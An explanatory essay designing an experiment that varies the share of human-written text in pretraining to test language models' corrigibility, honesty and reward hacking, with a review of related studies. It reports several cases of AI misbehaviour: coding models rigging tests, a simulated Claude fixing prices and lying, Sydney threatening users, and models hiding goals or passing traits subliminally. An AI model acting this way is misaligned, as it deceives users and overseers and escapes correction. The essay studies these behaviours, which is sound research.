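# Varying the share of human text in pretraining to test whether it makes language models safer

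## What is the experiment, and what claim would it test?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and some researchers think this is why the assistants behave in a fairly humane way. To test this idea, a laboratory could train five models of the same size and design, each on the same amount of data. The first model would train only on text that people wrote. For the second, the laboratory would replace a quarter of the human text with text from another language model, computer code, or sequences with no human meaning. The human share would fall to half for the third model, a quarter for the fourth, and zero for the fifth. The laboratory would then give all five the same tests to see whether they accept correction, are honest about their knowledge, and cheat when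 someone scores their work.

Five is an arbitrary number. The *human share* is the fraction of the data that people wrote, and *replacement data* is whatever fills the rest. A *substitution sweep* is a set of runs like this one, in which the total amount of data stays fixed while one kind replaces another.

### How a language model learns

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, which is modest by commercial standards. The data mixture is the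 share of text that comes from each source, such as web pages, books and code. The sweep changes this mixture while keeping everything else as constant as possible.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It has no fixed character of its own, but it needs some representation of the characters in a document to continue it well. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A base model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To predict that, a model has to represent what both people want.

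Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on example conversations and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining trains the model to predict what a document's author wrote next, while reinforcement learning trains it to do whatever earns a high grade, even if no person would have done it.

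### Corrigibility, honesty and reward hacking

All three tests concern dispositions, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, rather than capabilities. A locksmith is able to open his neighbour's front door but is not disposed to. Experiments on language models can easily confuse the two, because a model that fails to understand a question reveals nothing about its dispositions. In *It's All Training* (2026), for instance, researchers from the company PleIAs and several universities trained two 600-million-parameter models on ordinary human text, one on Wikipedia and the other on educational web documents. Neither gave a valid answer to a multiple-choice question until after post-training, but that failure is not evidence of dishonesty.

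Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, oversight and shutdown by the people responsible for it. A cook is corrigible in this sense if she thinks the sauce is fine but takes it off the heat when the head chef tells her to, and doesn't put it back when he leaves the room. She can argue with him as long as she doesn't work around him. In one test question, Tice and colleagues ask a model to imagine that it is designing its own successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators.

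Honesty is the disposition to say what one's information supports. A shop assistant who admits to not knowing whether a jacket is waterproof is honest. So is a passenger who gives a stranger the wrong departure time from an old timetable without realizing it is out of date. A model can also be honest but inaccurate. Varying the share of human text will produce many inaccurate models, because some kinds of replacement data teach very little about the world.

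Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure without doing the intended task. A call-centre worker whose bonus depends on short calls can earn it by hanging up on anyone with a difficult problem. Similarly, a coding model can rewrite the tests so that broken software passes them.

### The claim and its rivals

The experiment would test the claim that today's models are fairly safe because they imitate people. Pretraining teaches a model many human ways of behaving, and according to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, post-training then selects one character from that range and refines it. If the claim is true, safety should decline as the share of human text in pretraining falls, with models resisting correction, deceiving and cheating more often.

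One rival claim is that human text makes models more dangerous, because people lie, cheat, cling to power and write many stories about machines that rebel. If so, replacing human text should make models safer. The other is that authorship doesn't matter, because a model's dispositions depend on what its data contain. If so, a machine-written page would have the same effect as a human-written page with the same content.

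Whichever claim is right, the sweep only compares models with each other, so it could show that human text helps without showing that any of the models is safe enough to use. A model trained on no human text may also still have indirect human influence. The PleIAs team trained other models purely on machine-written text, but the programs that generated it had learned from people and worked from Wikipedia articles. Only data such as number sequences from a simple program would come close to removing human influence.

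### Why several shares and not just two

The cheapest version of the experiment needs only two models, one with human text and one without. Drug regulators have good reason to distrust that kind of design. Zidovudine (AZT), the first effective drug against HIV, reached patients on the basis of high-dose studies. Later studies found that lower doses worked as well and that patients tolerated them far better. The European Medicines Agency's *Dose Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994) cites this case and that of certain diuretics for high blood pressure, which companies first marketed at doses well above what patients needed, sometimes with harmful effects on their body chemistry. Comparing a drug with no drug can establish that the treatment works, but not how much a doctor should give.

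Similarly, if a model trained only on human text were honest and a model trained on none were not, a developer still would not know whether honesty requires 90% human text or only 5%.

A two-point comparison can also get the direction wrong, because a mixture may work better than either extreme. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained new models on textbook-style documents written by a language model. Models trained only on these textbooks predicted text notably worse than models trained only on ordinary web text, so a test of just those two extremes would have made the textbooks look useless. But a mixture of one third textbooks and two thirds web text overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while the reverse proportions stayed behind it.

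That result concerns skill at prediction, but others are closer to safety. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to a clean web collection, raising its share from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. The base models became steadily more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models strongly away from toxicity by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text grew, then rose again. Testing only 0 and 25% could have missed the dip. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers trained nine 120-billion-parameter models on between 10 million and 1.8 billion tokens of documents that describe bad behaviour and tie it to a special mode, in order to keep the behaviour out of ordinary use. Larger amounts did not reliably work better. One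 possible reason is that beyond a certain point the examples of bad behaviour influence the model more than the condition attached to them.

Testing several human shares also has a statistical advantage. Two training runs with identical data still differ somewhat by chance, so a gap between two models may mean little. In drug trials, the European Medicines Agency accepts a significant trend across all doses as evidence of an effect, even when no two doses differ significantly from each other. It also warns that investigators often discover at the end of a trial that every dose was on the plateau, where more of the drug adds nothing. A sweep with human shares of 50, 75 and 100% could fail in the same way, which is a reason to include some very low shares, perhaps 1% and 5%, alongside 0%.

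### Why the answer matters in practice

Developers are already lowering the human share of pretraining text, because good human text is finite and language models can write material that the web lacks, such as worked-out reasoning. According to *It's All Training*, many leading laboratories now build their own synthetic datasets to supplement pretraining. The PleIAs team generated almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and trained models only on that text. The resulting assistants follow instructions without separate post-training.

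For most developers, cost and capability favor a mixture of human and synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that when a third of the data was web text rephrased by a model, training could reach the same prediction error five to ten times faster than on web text alone, given a large enough data budget. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixtures of synthetic and original web text beat synthetic text alone for every style of rewriting it compared. So companies will probably want human shares in the middle of the range, where a test of the two extremes is least informative. These capability results don't show how honesty or corrigibility changes as the human share falls.

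Companies also devote a good deal of computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from grades and has no human example to copy. If models are decent because they imitate people, more reinforcement learning could weaken that influence, even in a model pretrained entirely on human text. The sweep varies only the pretraining data, so it would not measure the effect of reinforcement learning directly. But if the human share had a large effect, that would be a reason to look for one from reinforcement learning too.

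Some models have no human behaviour to imitate. The same kind of network that learns from sentences can learn from protein sequences, and in principle from telescope readings, factory sensors or the tracks of vehicles on a battlefield. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) compared models trained to fill in gaps in protein sequences with models trained to fill in gaps in text, scoring how well each model's internal activity matched recordings of human brains processing language. The protein models scored 0.03 at most, and the weakest text model scored 0.23. These scores don't measure how a protein model would act, and by itself such a model hardly acts at all. But if a developer used reinforcement learning to train a model that knew only sensor data to direct drones, that model would lack whatever protection comes from imitating people.

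Researchers have also begun to use *procedural data*, sequences that a simple program generates by fixed rules. Earlier studies used them in place of ordinary pretraining data, and *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also examines them as a supplement to it. They are the cleanest replacement data available for the sweep because they don't reflect any person's habits.

### Has anyone run it?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to measure corrigibility, honesty and reward hacking while varying the share of human text in pretraining. The field moves quickly, so another search would be useful before planning the experiment.

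Separate studies have each done part of this experiment. Kang and colleagues varied the human share at 100, 67, 33 and 0%, in a project that trained more than a thousand models, but their main measure was prediction error. Tice and colleagues measured dispositions, and found that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate at which base models chose the misaligned option from 45% to 9% on one set of questions. Those documents made up only about 1% of the data, so the human share hardly changed, and the result is evidence about the effect of what is written about AI more than of who wrote it. The PleIAs team compared pretraining on all-human and all-machine-written data, but measured skill and factual accuracy. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared the effects of human and synthetic text on how models respond to harmful requests, but used the text in fine-tuning,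 after pretraining.

Cost is part of the explanation. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested four shares of "misaligned" examples in pretraining, but in an artificial language with a very small model. They call full sweeps of this kind in natural language computationally prohibitive for a single study, which seems too pessimistic. Each run by Tice and colleagues took roughly 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, so five such models would need about 100,000 hours. Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used more than that in total, though on older chips. Li and colleagues trained each of their billion-parameter models in under 12 hours on 16 H100s, so all twelve runs took less than 2,400 chip-hours, which a university group could afford. A harder problem than cost is that a model this small, trained on little or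 no human text, might not understand an instruction to shut down well enough for its response to count as obedience or resistance.

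## Why might human text make a model safer, or less safe?

Researchers who expect the share of human text to affect safety disagree about whether more of it makes models safer or less safe, and those who agree on the direction give different reasons. The reasons affect the design of the sweep because they lead to different predictions about the effect of replacing human text with, say, code or machine-written stories.

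### Imitation keeps behaviour within the human range

Some alignment researchers argue that models behave roughly like humans when they gain abilities by imitation, as in pretraining, but ruthlessly pursue the score when they gain them by reinforcement learning. On this view, more reinforcement learning dilutes the decency that a model learned from human text.

On this view, today's models are mostly decent because they still get most of their abilities from imitation. As an invented example, suppose a program that picks tokens at random would complete some task once in 10^100 attempts. Pretraining, the imitation stage, raises the success rate to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to nine in ten. Reinforcement learning makes the product worth selling, but it contributes only about 10 doublings of the success rate, compared with about 322 from pretraining.

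The written reasoning of current models also suggests that reinforcement learning hasn't transformed them completely. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer. Most of that text is still readable, even though reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer and so does little to keep the reasoning readable.

Supporters also point to the style of misbehaviour. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed people in early 2023 by threatening users and telling a journalist that it loved him. Its developers had apparently used no reinforcement learning. Sydney acted like a jealous or wounded person, whereas a coding model that rigs its own tests does so only to get a higher reward. Other cases are harder to classify. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, running a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other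 sellers and lied in negotiations. Reinforcement learning could have caused this, but business people have long done both, so the model could also have learned it from human text.

The weak point of the argument is the step from how much a model learns in pretraining to how much that learning matters for safety. Much of it is facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, that have no bearing on safety. Goals may take very little information to specify, just as a single word can order an army to attack after years of training. If reinforcement learning sets the goals, it hardly matters that it supplied only ten doublings out of 332. Human text is also very varied. It includes con men's letters and novels narrated by murderers, and reinforcement learning could amplify any of it.

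Defenders reply that pretraining supplies goals too. A base model given "I'm cold" may well continue the text with the speaker putting on a coat, and once a model can use tools, the same prediction can become an action. This counters the claim that pretraining has nothing to do with goals, but it doesn't establish how much reinforcement learning it would take to remove the human influence.

The argument is about imitation and reward rather than authorship, which complicates the sweep. A model that learns from machine-written text is still imitating people indirectly, so it should pick up most human habits. But if the model that wrote the text had gone through heavy reinforcement learning, the text would pass on some of the effects of that training. Two sweeps with identical human shares could therefore produce different results because their synthetic text came from different generators.

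Small errors could also add up if each generation of models learns mostly from the one before, until the characters in the text no longer resemble decent people. Human culture drifts too, but every new generation of people has human brains, which pull it back towards something people can live with, and language models have nothing similar. This is speculation, and an ordinary sweep wouldn't test it, because its synthetic text is only about one copy away from human writing. A laboratory would have to use the models from one sweep to write the training data for the next.

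### Human text supplies the characters

Marks and his co-authors at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, offer a different explanation, the persona selection model. On this account, a language model learns many characters from human text, and post-training selects the assistant from among them, with each example making the assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which narrow training had surprisingly broad effects. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the broad effect went away. This makes sense if training conveys something about character. Marks and colleagues compare the difference to that between praising a child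 for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

Descriptions can shape the character without any examples. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Stories about AI seem to have a similar influence. When someone started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example from writing about AI takeover, and it's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded it.

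Measurements inside the models are consistent with this explanation. One internal feature that drives the broad misbehaviour is also active when a model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the internal activity of base models as accurately as in post-trained models, so post-training can't have created that representation.

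Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the chosen character explains. At one extreme, the network could run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no aims of its own. At the other, it could be an alien agent wearing the character as a mask. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters for a purpose that none of them has, such as keeping a user engaged.

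One experiment shows that post-training can affect what a model writes as the user, not just as the assistant. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide between a harmless probability question and a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model usually split about evenly between the two results. Perhaps the assistant's preferences influence everything the network writes, or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

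There are also reasons to expect characters to matter less in future. Networks with no pretraining have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a human character. Much longer post-training could make language models depend less on characters too, as could work with sensor readings or genetic data, where human characters offer little guidance. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign of this during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially that year. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a more distant objection that no sweep on present models could settle: a model with a humane character would still not learn and grow as people do, so its values could diverge from human ones as it became superintelligent.

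Language models can write stories with characters too. If a machine-written story about an honest nurse teaches honesty as well as a human-written one, the share of human text matters only because human text describes so many people.

### Human text supplies concepts early

A model needs some representation of cruelty before a developer can steer it away from cruelty. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) investigated when such representations form. They examined 17 of the snapshots that the developers of OLMo-3, a seven-billion-parameter model, published from throughout its training. As a model processes text, its internal activity at any layer is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space that corresponds to a trait.

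To find the direction for "evil", the researchers described a character called Alex who intends to cause harm, placed him in a situation such as finding a neighbour's wallet, and had the model continue the text. They did the same with a harmless Alex. A second language model scored each continuation for evil and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed on both. They then averaged the internal activity over the evil continuations and subtracted the average for the harmless ones.

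The result could still be an accident of wording, so they tested whether it changed behaviour. While a model wrote about new, neutral situations, they pushed its internal activity in the direction they had found:

new activity = old activity + c × μ × (v ÷ length of v)

Here v is the persona vector, μ is the average size of the activity at that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. The push is a fixed fraction of μ, so it is comparable between early and late snapshots even though their activity differs a good deal in size. If steering makes the model's text more evil, the vector has captured something the model uses. In one comparison, steering clearly raised the average evil score, from under 2 to about 14 out of 100.

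Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The effect for evil levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early snapshots could also steer the fully post-trained assistant. The earliest vectors only partly resembled the final ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The resemblance is still real, because two random directions in so many dimensions would score very close to 0.

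Post-training seems to have strengthened or weakened these traits without replacing them. The largest reductions in evil and in sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, came from the stage that trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got broadly similar results on a second model, Apertus-8B, except that evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Early vectors may therefore persist less well in some models than in others.

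The study includes no model trained without human text, so it can't show that the concepts depend on human authors. It does suggest that a small amount of text may be enough. Twelve billion tokens is about 2% of a training run the size of Tice and colleagues' runs. If a model needs no more than that, a sweep would show little change between 100% and 5% human text and a sharp change somewhere below 5%. This is only a rough guide, since 12 billion tokens at the start of training may not have the same effect as 12 billion scattered through it.

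A concept of cruelty also has two uses. The vector that lets a developer turn the trait down lets someone else turn it up.

### Human text also teaches deceit and cruelty

Human text might make a model less safe by teaching it human selfishness. Evolution left people inclined to favour themselves and their relatives, and their writing records the results, from small lies to massacres. A model that learns to predict this writing learns how to do what it describes. Post-training makes bad behaviour less likely, but the ability remains, and a clever prompt can bring it out. Even a model as decent as the average person might not be safe. Courts, police and elections keep ordinary selfishness in check, and most rulers whom nobody could stop have behaved badly. Those institutions would not restrain a system far more capable than the people running them.

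Fiction makes this worse because many of its machines are murderous, like HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and his co-authors also point out that some traits developers want, such as being comfortable with being turned off or modified, are rare in any fiction. People generally don't want to die, and neither do the characters they write, so human text gives a model many examples of honest people but very few of people who would accept being shut down.

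Some alignment researchers have therefore proposed training a model entirely on synthetic text in which AI characters always act for the good of humanity and comment whenever a human behaves badly. The human characters would keep all their faults, because a model that had only read about good behavior would know nothing about real people and would serve them badly. Markers would show who was speaking, and software would keep the finished model speaking as the AI, except when quoting someone.

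The usual objection is that people and existing models would have to write and check all this text, and would repeatedly make the same mistakes. A model learns a consistent mistake as well as it learns anything else. Having several copies of the model check each other doesn't help much if they all learned the same mistake.

An AI character that acts for the good of humanity will accept shutdown only if someone convinces it that shutdown serves that good. A dataset of such characters could therefore make a model more honest but less corrigible, unless it also includes examples of deferring to people.

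In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried something similar but kept the human text. A language model wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the documents, including all the harmful ones, judging each passage by a written set of principles. The researchers trained three-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They included the comments throughout pretraining for some models and only in its last stage for others, then gave all of them the same post-training. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the models trained on the comments from the start did 19 percentage points better at avoiding the risky choice than those trained on them only at the end. In smaller models the gap was about 4 points.

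Early comments weren't better at everything, since comments in the last stage alone were enough to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The benefits shrank when the post-training examples didn't match the character in the comments. Minder and colleagues added only about half a percent to the data, so their result is little evidence about the effect of the human share. But it shows that a machine can write a character worth imitating, which counts against any explanation that assumes only people can.

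A cruder idea is to leave harmful material out of the training data. Goedecke, in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, argues that this is the real attraction of synthetic data for companies that release models for anyone to download and modify. His example is Microsoft's Phi series, which he describes as trained exclusively on machine-written text and hand-curated textbooks. The developer controls all the training data and can include as many polite refusals as it likes. The goal, he says, is that a model trained on nothing nasty never learns to be nasty. The drawback, in his view, is that the model scores well on benchmarks but disappoints in use.

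Goedecke also guesses that OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss, the two open models it released in August 2025, because the models know a lot about science and little about popular culture, and because Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi work, had moved to OpenAI. He calls this a bet and says he has no inside knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) partly supports the guess. It describes trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, filtered for harmful content, especially on biological weapons, but it does not mention synthetic data. It also attributes the models' personality to reinforcement learning techniques similar to those used for OpenAI's other products, so even if Goedecke is right about the data, gpt-oss would be poor evidence that the data produced the personality.

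Removing harmful text from the training data may not be enough to make a model safe. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial world of drugs and their effects so that they could control everything a model read. Some sentences described a drug's effects, including harmful ones. Others started from an effect and named a drug that would cause it. The researchers removed every sentence that started from a harmful effect and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. The model could still infer which drug would cause a given harm. It named one in 31% of attempts when an attacker wrote the first words of its response, and in 43% after further training on harmless examples.

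Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%. These tests measure whether an attacker can extract dangerous information, which is closer to capability than to disposition. They show that a developer can't infer a model's capabilities from a list of its training texts, but not that a model trained on clean text would lie or resist correction.

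### What each account predicts

The table gives the change in safety that each account leads one to expect as replacement data takes the place of human text.

| Account | Synthetic text | Code | Procedural data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation keeps behaviour within the human range | Little change, unless reinforcement learning heavily shaped the generator | Moderate decline, since code shows only a narrow part of human behaviour | Steep decline |
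| Human text supplies the characters | Better or worse, depending on who appears in it | Decline, since few characters appear | Steep decline, since no characters appear |
| Human text supplies concepts early | Little change if the text covers the same concepts | Little change until the human share is very low | Little change until the human share is very low |
| Human text teaches deceit and cruelty | Improvement if the text shows good conduct | Some improvement | Improvement, as long as the model still understands the test |

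The entries for code are the least certain. People wrote much of the code available for training, and code collections include comments and arguments about bugs. They also include many tests that someone changed until the program passed, so code might affect reward hacking more than honesty.

The accounts differ most in what they predict for procedural data, such as the output of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by a simple rule. This data contains no lies and no stories about murderous robots. Diluting human text with it should make a model safer if human vices are the main problem, but less safe if characters or human habits are what keep a model safe. A model pretrained only on procedural data, though, would have no concept of honesty or deceit, and post-training would have to teach it both. The accounts are easier to tell apart when human text makes up perhaps 5 or 10%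 of the data, because the model can still follow a question.

Synthetic text can help separate the effect of imitating humans from the effect of the characters a model reads about. A laboratory could train two models with the human share held at 25%, filling the rest of one model's data with machine-written textbooks that contain no people and the rest of the other's with machine-written stories about honest people and AI systems that accept shutdown. The same generator would write both sets, so if only imitation mattered, there would be little reason to expect a difference in safety. The persona selection model predicts that the stories will produce the safer assistant. It also predicts a larger gain in corrigibility than in honesty, because human writing already has plenty of honest characters.

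## What counts as human text, and what could replace it?

To set a model's human share at 25%, a laboratory has to decide which tokens count as human. Human influence on a text is a matter of degree. The simplest rule, counting whatever a person typed, would exclude a person's page that a language model rewrote while keeping nearly everything in it, and would include a chatbot's paragraph that a person typed out. Each kind of replacement data removes a different part of the human influence.

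### Degrees of human origin

Suppose a cyclist writes a web page about mending a puncture. She decides which facts to include, how to explain them, and whether to complain about a relative who never returned her pump. If a language model paraphrases her page in the style of an encyclopedia, the new version keeps her facts and most of her explanation, but the model chooses the words and probably leaves out the complaint.

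A chapter on bicycle repair that a model writes from a short prompt is further from any particular person. The model still learned about punctures and how to explain things patiently from thousands of human authors. But developers usually generate training text with post-trained models, so the chapter also reflects the habits of an assistant.

Reasoning traces, the text a model produces while it works through a problem, are even further removed from human text. After reinforcement learning they are still mostly in ordinary language, but the habits that remain are those that earned a high grade.

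If one company publishes a model's reasoning traces and another adds them to its pretraining data, the second company's model only learns to predict text. Some alignment researchers argue that this should still count as reinforcement learning, because the behaviour the model imitates came from reward and not from people. If they are right, filling a mixture with reasoning traces would both lower the human share and add second-hand reinforcement learning. Nobody could tell which had changed the model's behaviour, so traces would need to be tested in separate runs.

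Developers have good practical reasons to use reasoning data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that adding a large, varied collection of it to a trillion-token pretraining run raised maths scores by 28.4% and code scores by 9%. In a much smaller test, *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on a mix of worked maths solutions and maths web pages. Prediction error was lowest when the solutions made up 20% of the data, and saving them for later in training did not help. Not all reasoning data comes from a model that has gone through reinforcement learning, so a laboratory would have to check where each dataset came from.

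Procedural data is the most remote, since people contribute only the rule and the decision to use it.

Entirely human text is also hard to find. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people have put a great deal of machine-written text on the web, usually without labelling it. If a fifth of the supposedly human text in a sweep were machine-written, the true human share would run from 0 to 80% instead of 0 to 100%, and the results would understate the effect of each percentage point by about a fifth. Using only pages collected before late 2022 reduces the problem, but those pages still include machine translations and automatically generated spam, and a model trained on them would have no information about later events.

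### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Machine-written text can also pass on traits of the model that wrote it, even when no reader could find those traits in the text. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes their experiment. Cloud's team gave one model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write data such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out explicit references to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student acquired the same preference.

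In those experiments, the transfer worked when teacher and student started as copies of the same model, and failed when they started from different random parameters. The proposed explanation is that giving the teacher a preference for elephants moves its parameters slightly in some direction, which also slightly changes the numbers it generates. A student that starts from the same parameters can best reproduce those numbers by moving in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. A model with different parameters needs a different adjustment to reproduce the same numbers, and that adjustment need not affect its preference for elephants.

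Later work fits this explanation. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) steered models with directions much like persona vectors. Steering a model toward a trait helped it predict text from a copy of itself with that trait, but helped less reliably with text from a different model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment that traced most of the transfer to a few tokens, at the rare points where teachers with different traits would have written different things.

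Tang and her co-authors showed that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. They worked mainly with base models of 160 million parameters and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were copies of the same model, 97% of students became more likely to name the animal than any of the controls, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students did so, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Preferences also passed between models of different sizes and designs, with similarly small effects.

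Each model in a sweep would start from its own random parameters, so it should pick up little of another model's preferences from number sequences alone. Seeing the sequences early in pretraining would also limit this, because Tang and colleagues found that snapshots from that stage acquired hardly any preference from them. But prose can carry more than numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two other groups that passed preferences between different families of models through filtered ordinary text. An assistant's paraphrase of the puncture page could therefore carry some of the assistant's character along with the cyclist's advice.

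It is unclear how much this matters for safety. Tang's experiments concern preferences for animals, trees and colours, and a willingness to accept shutdown may not spread in the same way. A laboratory could test this by generating its synthetic text twice, once with a post-trained assistant and once with a model that has had no post-training. If the two sets covered the same material but the models trained on them differed in corrigibility, the generator's character would be a likely cause.

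### Synthetic text

Synthetic text keeps more of what people wrote than any other replacement. Paraphrasing removes individual voices, typing errors and probably many of the insults, but it leaves the facts, the concepts and most of the characters. Models also learn well from synthetic text.

Kang and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on quantity. They used a seven-billion-parameter chat model to produce three kinds of text: web pages rewritten as clear encyclopedic prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters written from keywords found on web pages. Besides the coarse comparison of four mixtures, they trained about 400 models with synthetic shares of 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, 50 and 100% to find the share with the lowest prediction error.

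For encyclopedic paraphrases, the best share was about 30% at every size tested. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often under 5% in small runs and grew with scale, but it generally stayed below the best share for paraphrases. The 30% figure is approximate because the tested shares jump from 20% to 50%.

At a fixed model size, mixtures containing 33% and 67% paraphrased text performed about equally well, and paraphrased text alone was roughly as good as web text alone. A laboratory could therefore lower the human share from 100% to zero without making its models much less capable, so any change in their honesty or corrigibility would be easier to interpret. Paraphrases also keep the content nearly constant, so they are the best material for testing whether authorship itself matters.

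However, Kang and colleagues project that purely paraphrased text will fall behind web text for larger models. They also used unfiltered web text, and synthetic text might compare less well with the carefully selected pages that commercial developers use.

A larger generator does not necessarily produce better text. Text from a model with eight billion parameters was more useful than text from one with three billion, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and its encyclopedic paraphrases were consistently worse. A sweep can therefore use a smaller generator, which keeps costs down, and a laboratory could choose the generator for its training history rather than its size.

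Textbook-style data has a longer record in commercial models, starting with Microsoft's Phi series. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, released in 2024, saw the main benefit in reasoning, at training budgets so large that more web text adds little. The developers also acknowledged that such data can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it more likely to hallucinate.

All of these generators had already been trained as assistants. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using a generator that had learned only from the pretraining documents. They first found pairs of related documents in the collection, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They then trained a base model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. Finally, they gave this model documents from the collection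 and had it write new ones.

The results are looser than paraphrases. Given a forum post comparing coffee houses in San Diego, the generator wrote an essay about espresso machines in one attempt and a gushing review in another. The review praised one café's baristas, whom the original author had called average.

Yang's team tested the method on three-billion-parameter models with a limited supply of human text. The comparison model read 10 billion tokens of web text 20 times. The new model read the same text 12.5 times, and the rest of its 200 billion training tokens were 75 billion tokens of unrepeated synthetic text. Its average accuracy on question-answering tests was 2.3 points higher than the comparison model's. A model trained on 200 billion tokens of fresh web text scored 5.5 points higher than the comparison model, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times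 as much real data. In a run five times as long, it provided 48%.

This method gives the sweep machine-written text with no influence from an assistant's post-training, but the text is less accurate. An automated check found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment and 9% from the larger one, compared with 2% of real documents. A model trained mostly on such text would learn many falsehoods, which would make its honesty harder to measure.

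A more general worry about synthetic text is model collapse, a decline in quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Each generation reproduces common patterns more faithfully than rare ones, so variety shrinks. Researchers first studied collapse over repeated cycles of training, but some later argued on theoretical grounds that a single round could do harm, even when only 1% of the data is synthetic.

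Kang and colleagues tested a single round at much larger scale, with mixed results. Mixtures with paraphrased text showed no decline. The weaker results with textbooks roughly matched the theory. Synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary than web text, although this alone didn't explain which mixtures worked best. If rare material disappears first, even a single round might remove unusual characters and minority opinions, and losing them could affect a model's dispositions well before it affected test scores.

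### Code

People wrote most existing code, so replacing prose with code changes the kind of human text more than the amount. It removes most conversation, storytelling and description, but code still contains comments, error messages and names that reveal a purpose. A function called "refund_customer", for example, implies that there are customers and that someone may owe them money. If human text means anything a person wrote, replacing prose with code wouldn't lower the human share. The results would be easier to interpret if the laboratory reported the share of ordinary prose separately from the share of text that people wrote.

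Earlier studies, such as *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024), examined how code in the training data affects a model's other abilities. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine pretraining mixtures in which code made up 25, 35 or 45% of the data. In models with a billion parameters, scores on two tests of everyday physical knowledge fell as the share of code rose, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.77, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. One likely reason is that code rarely describes physical objects and what happens to them.

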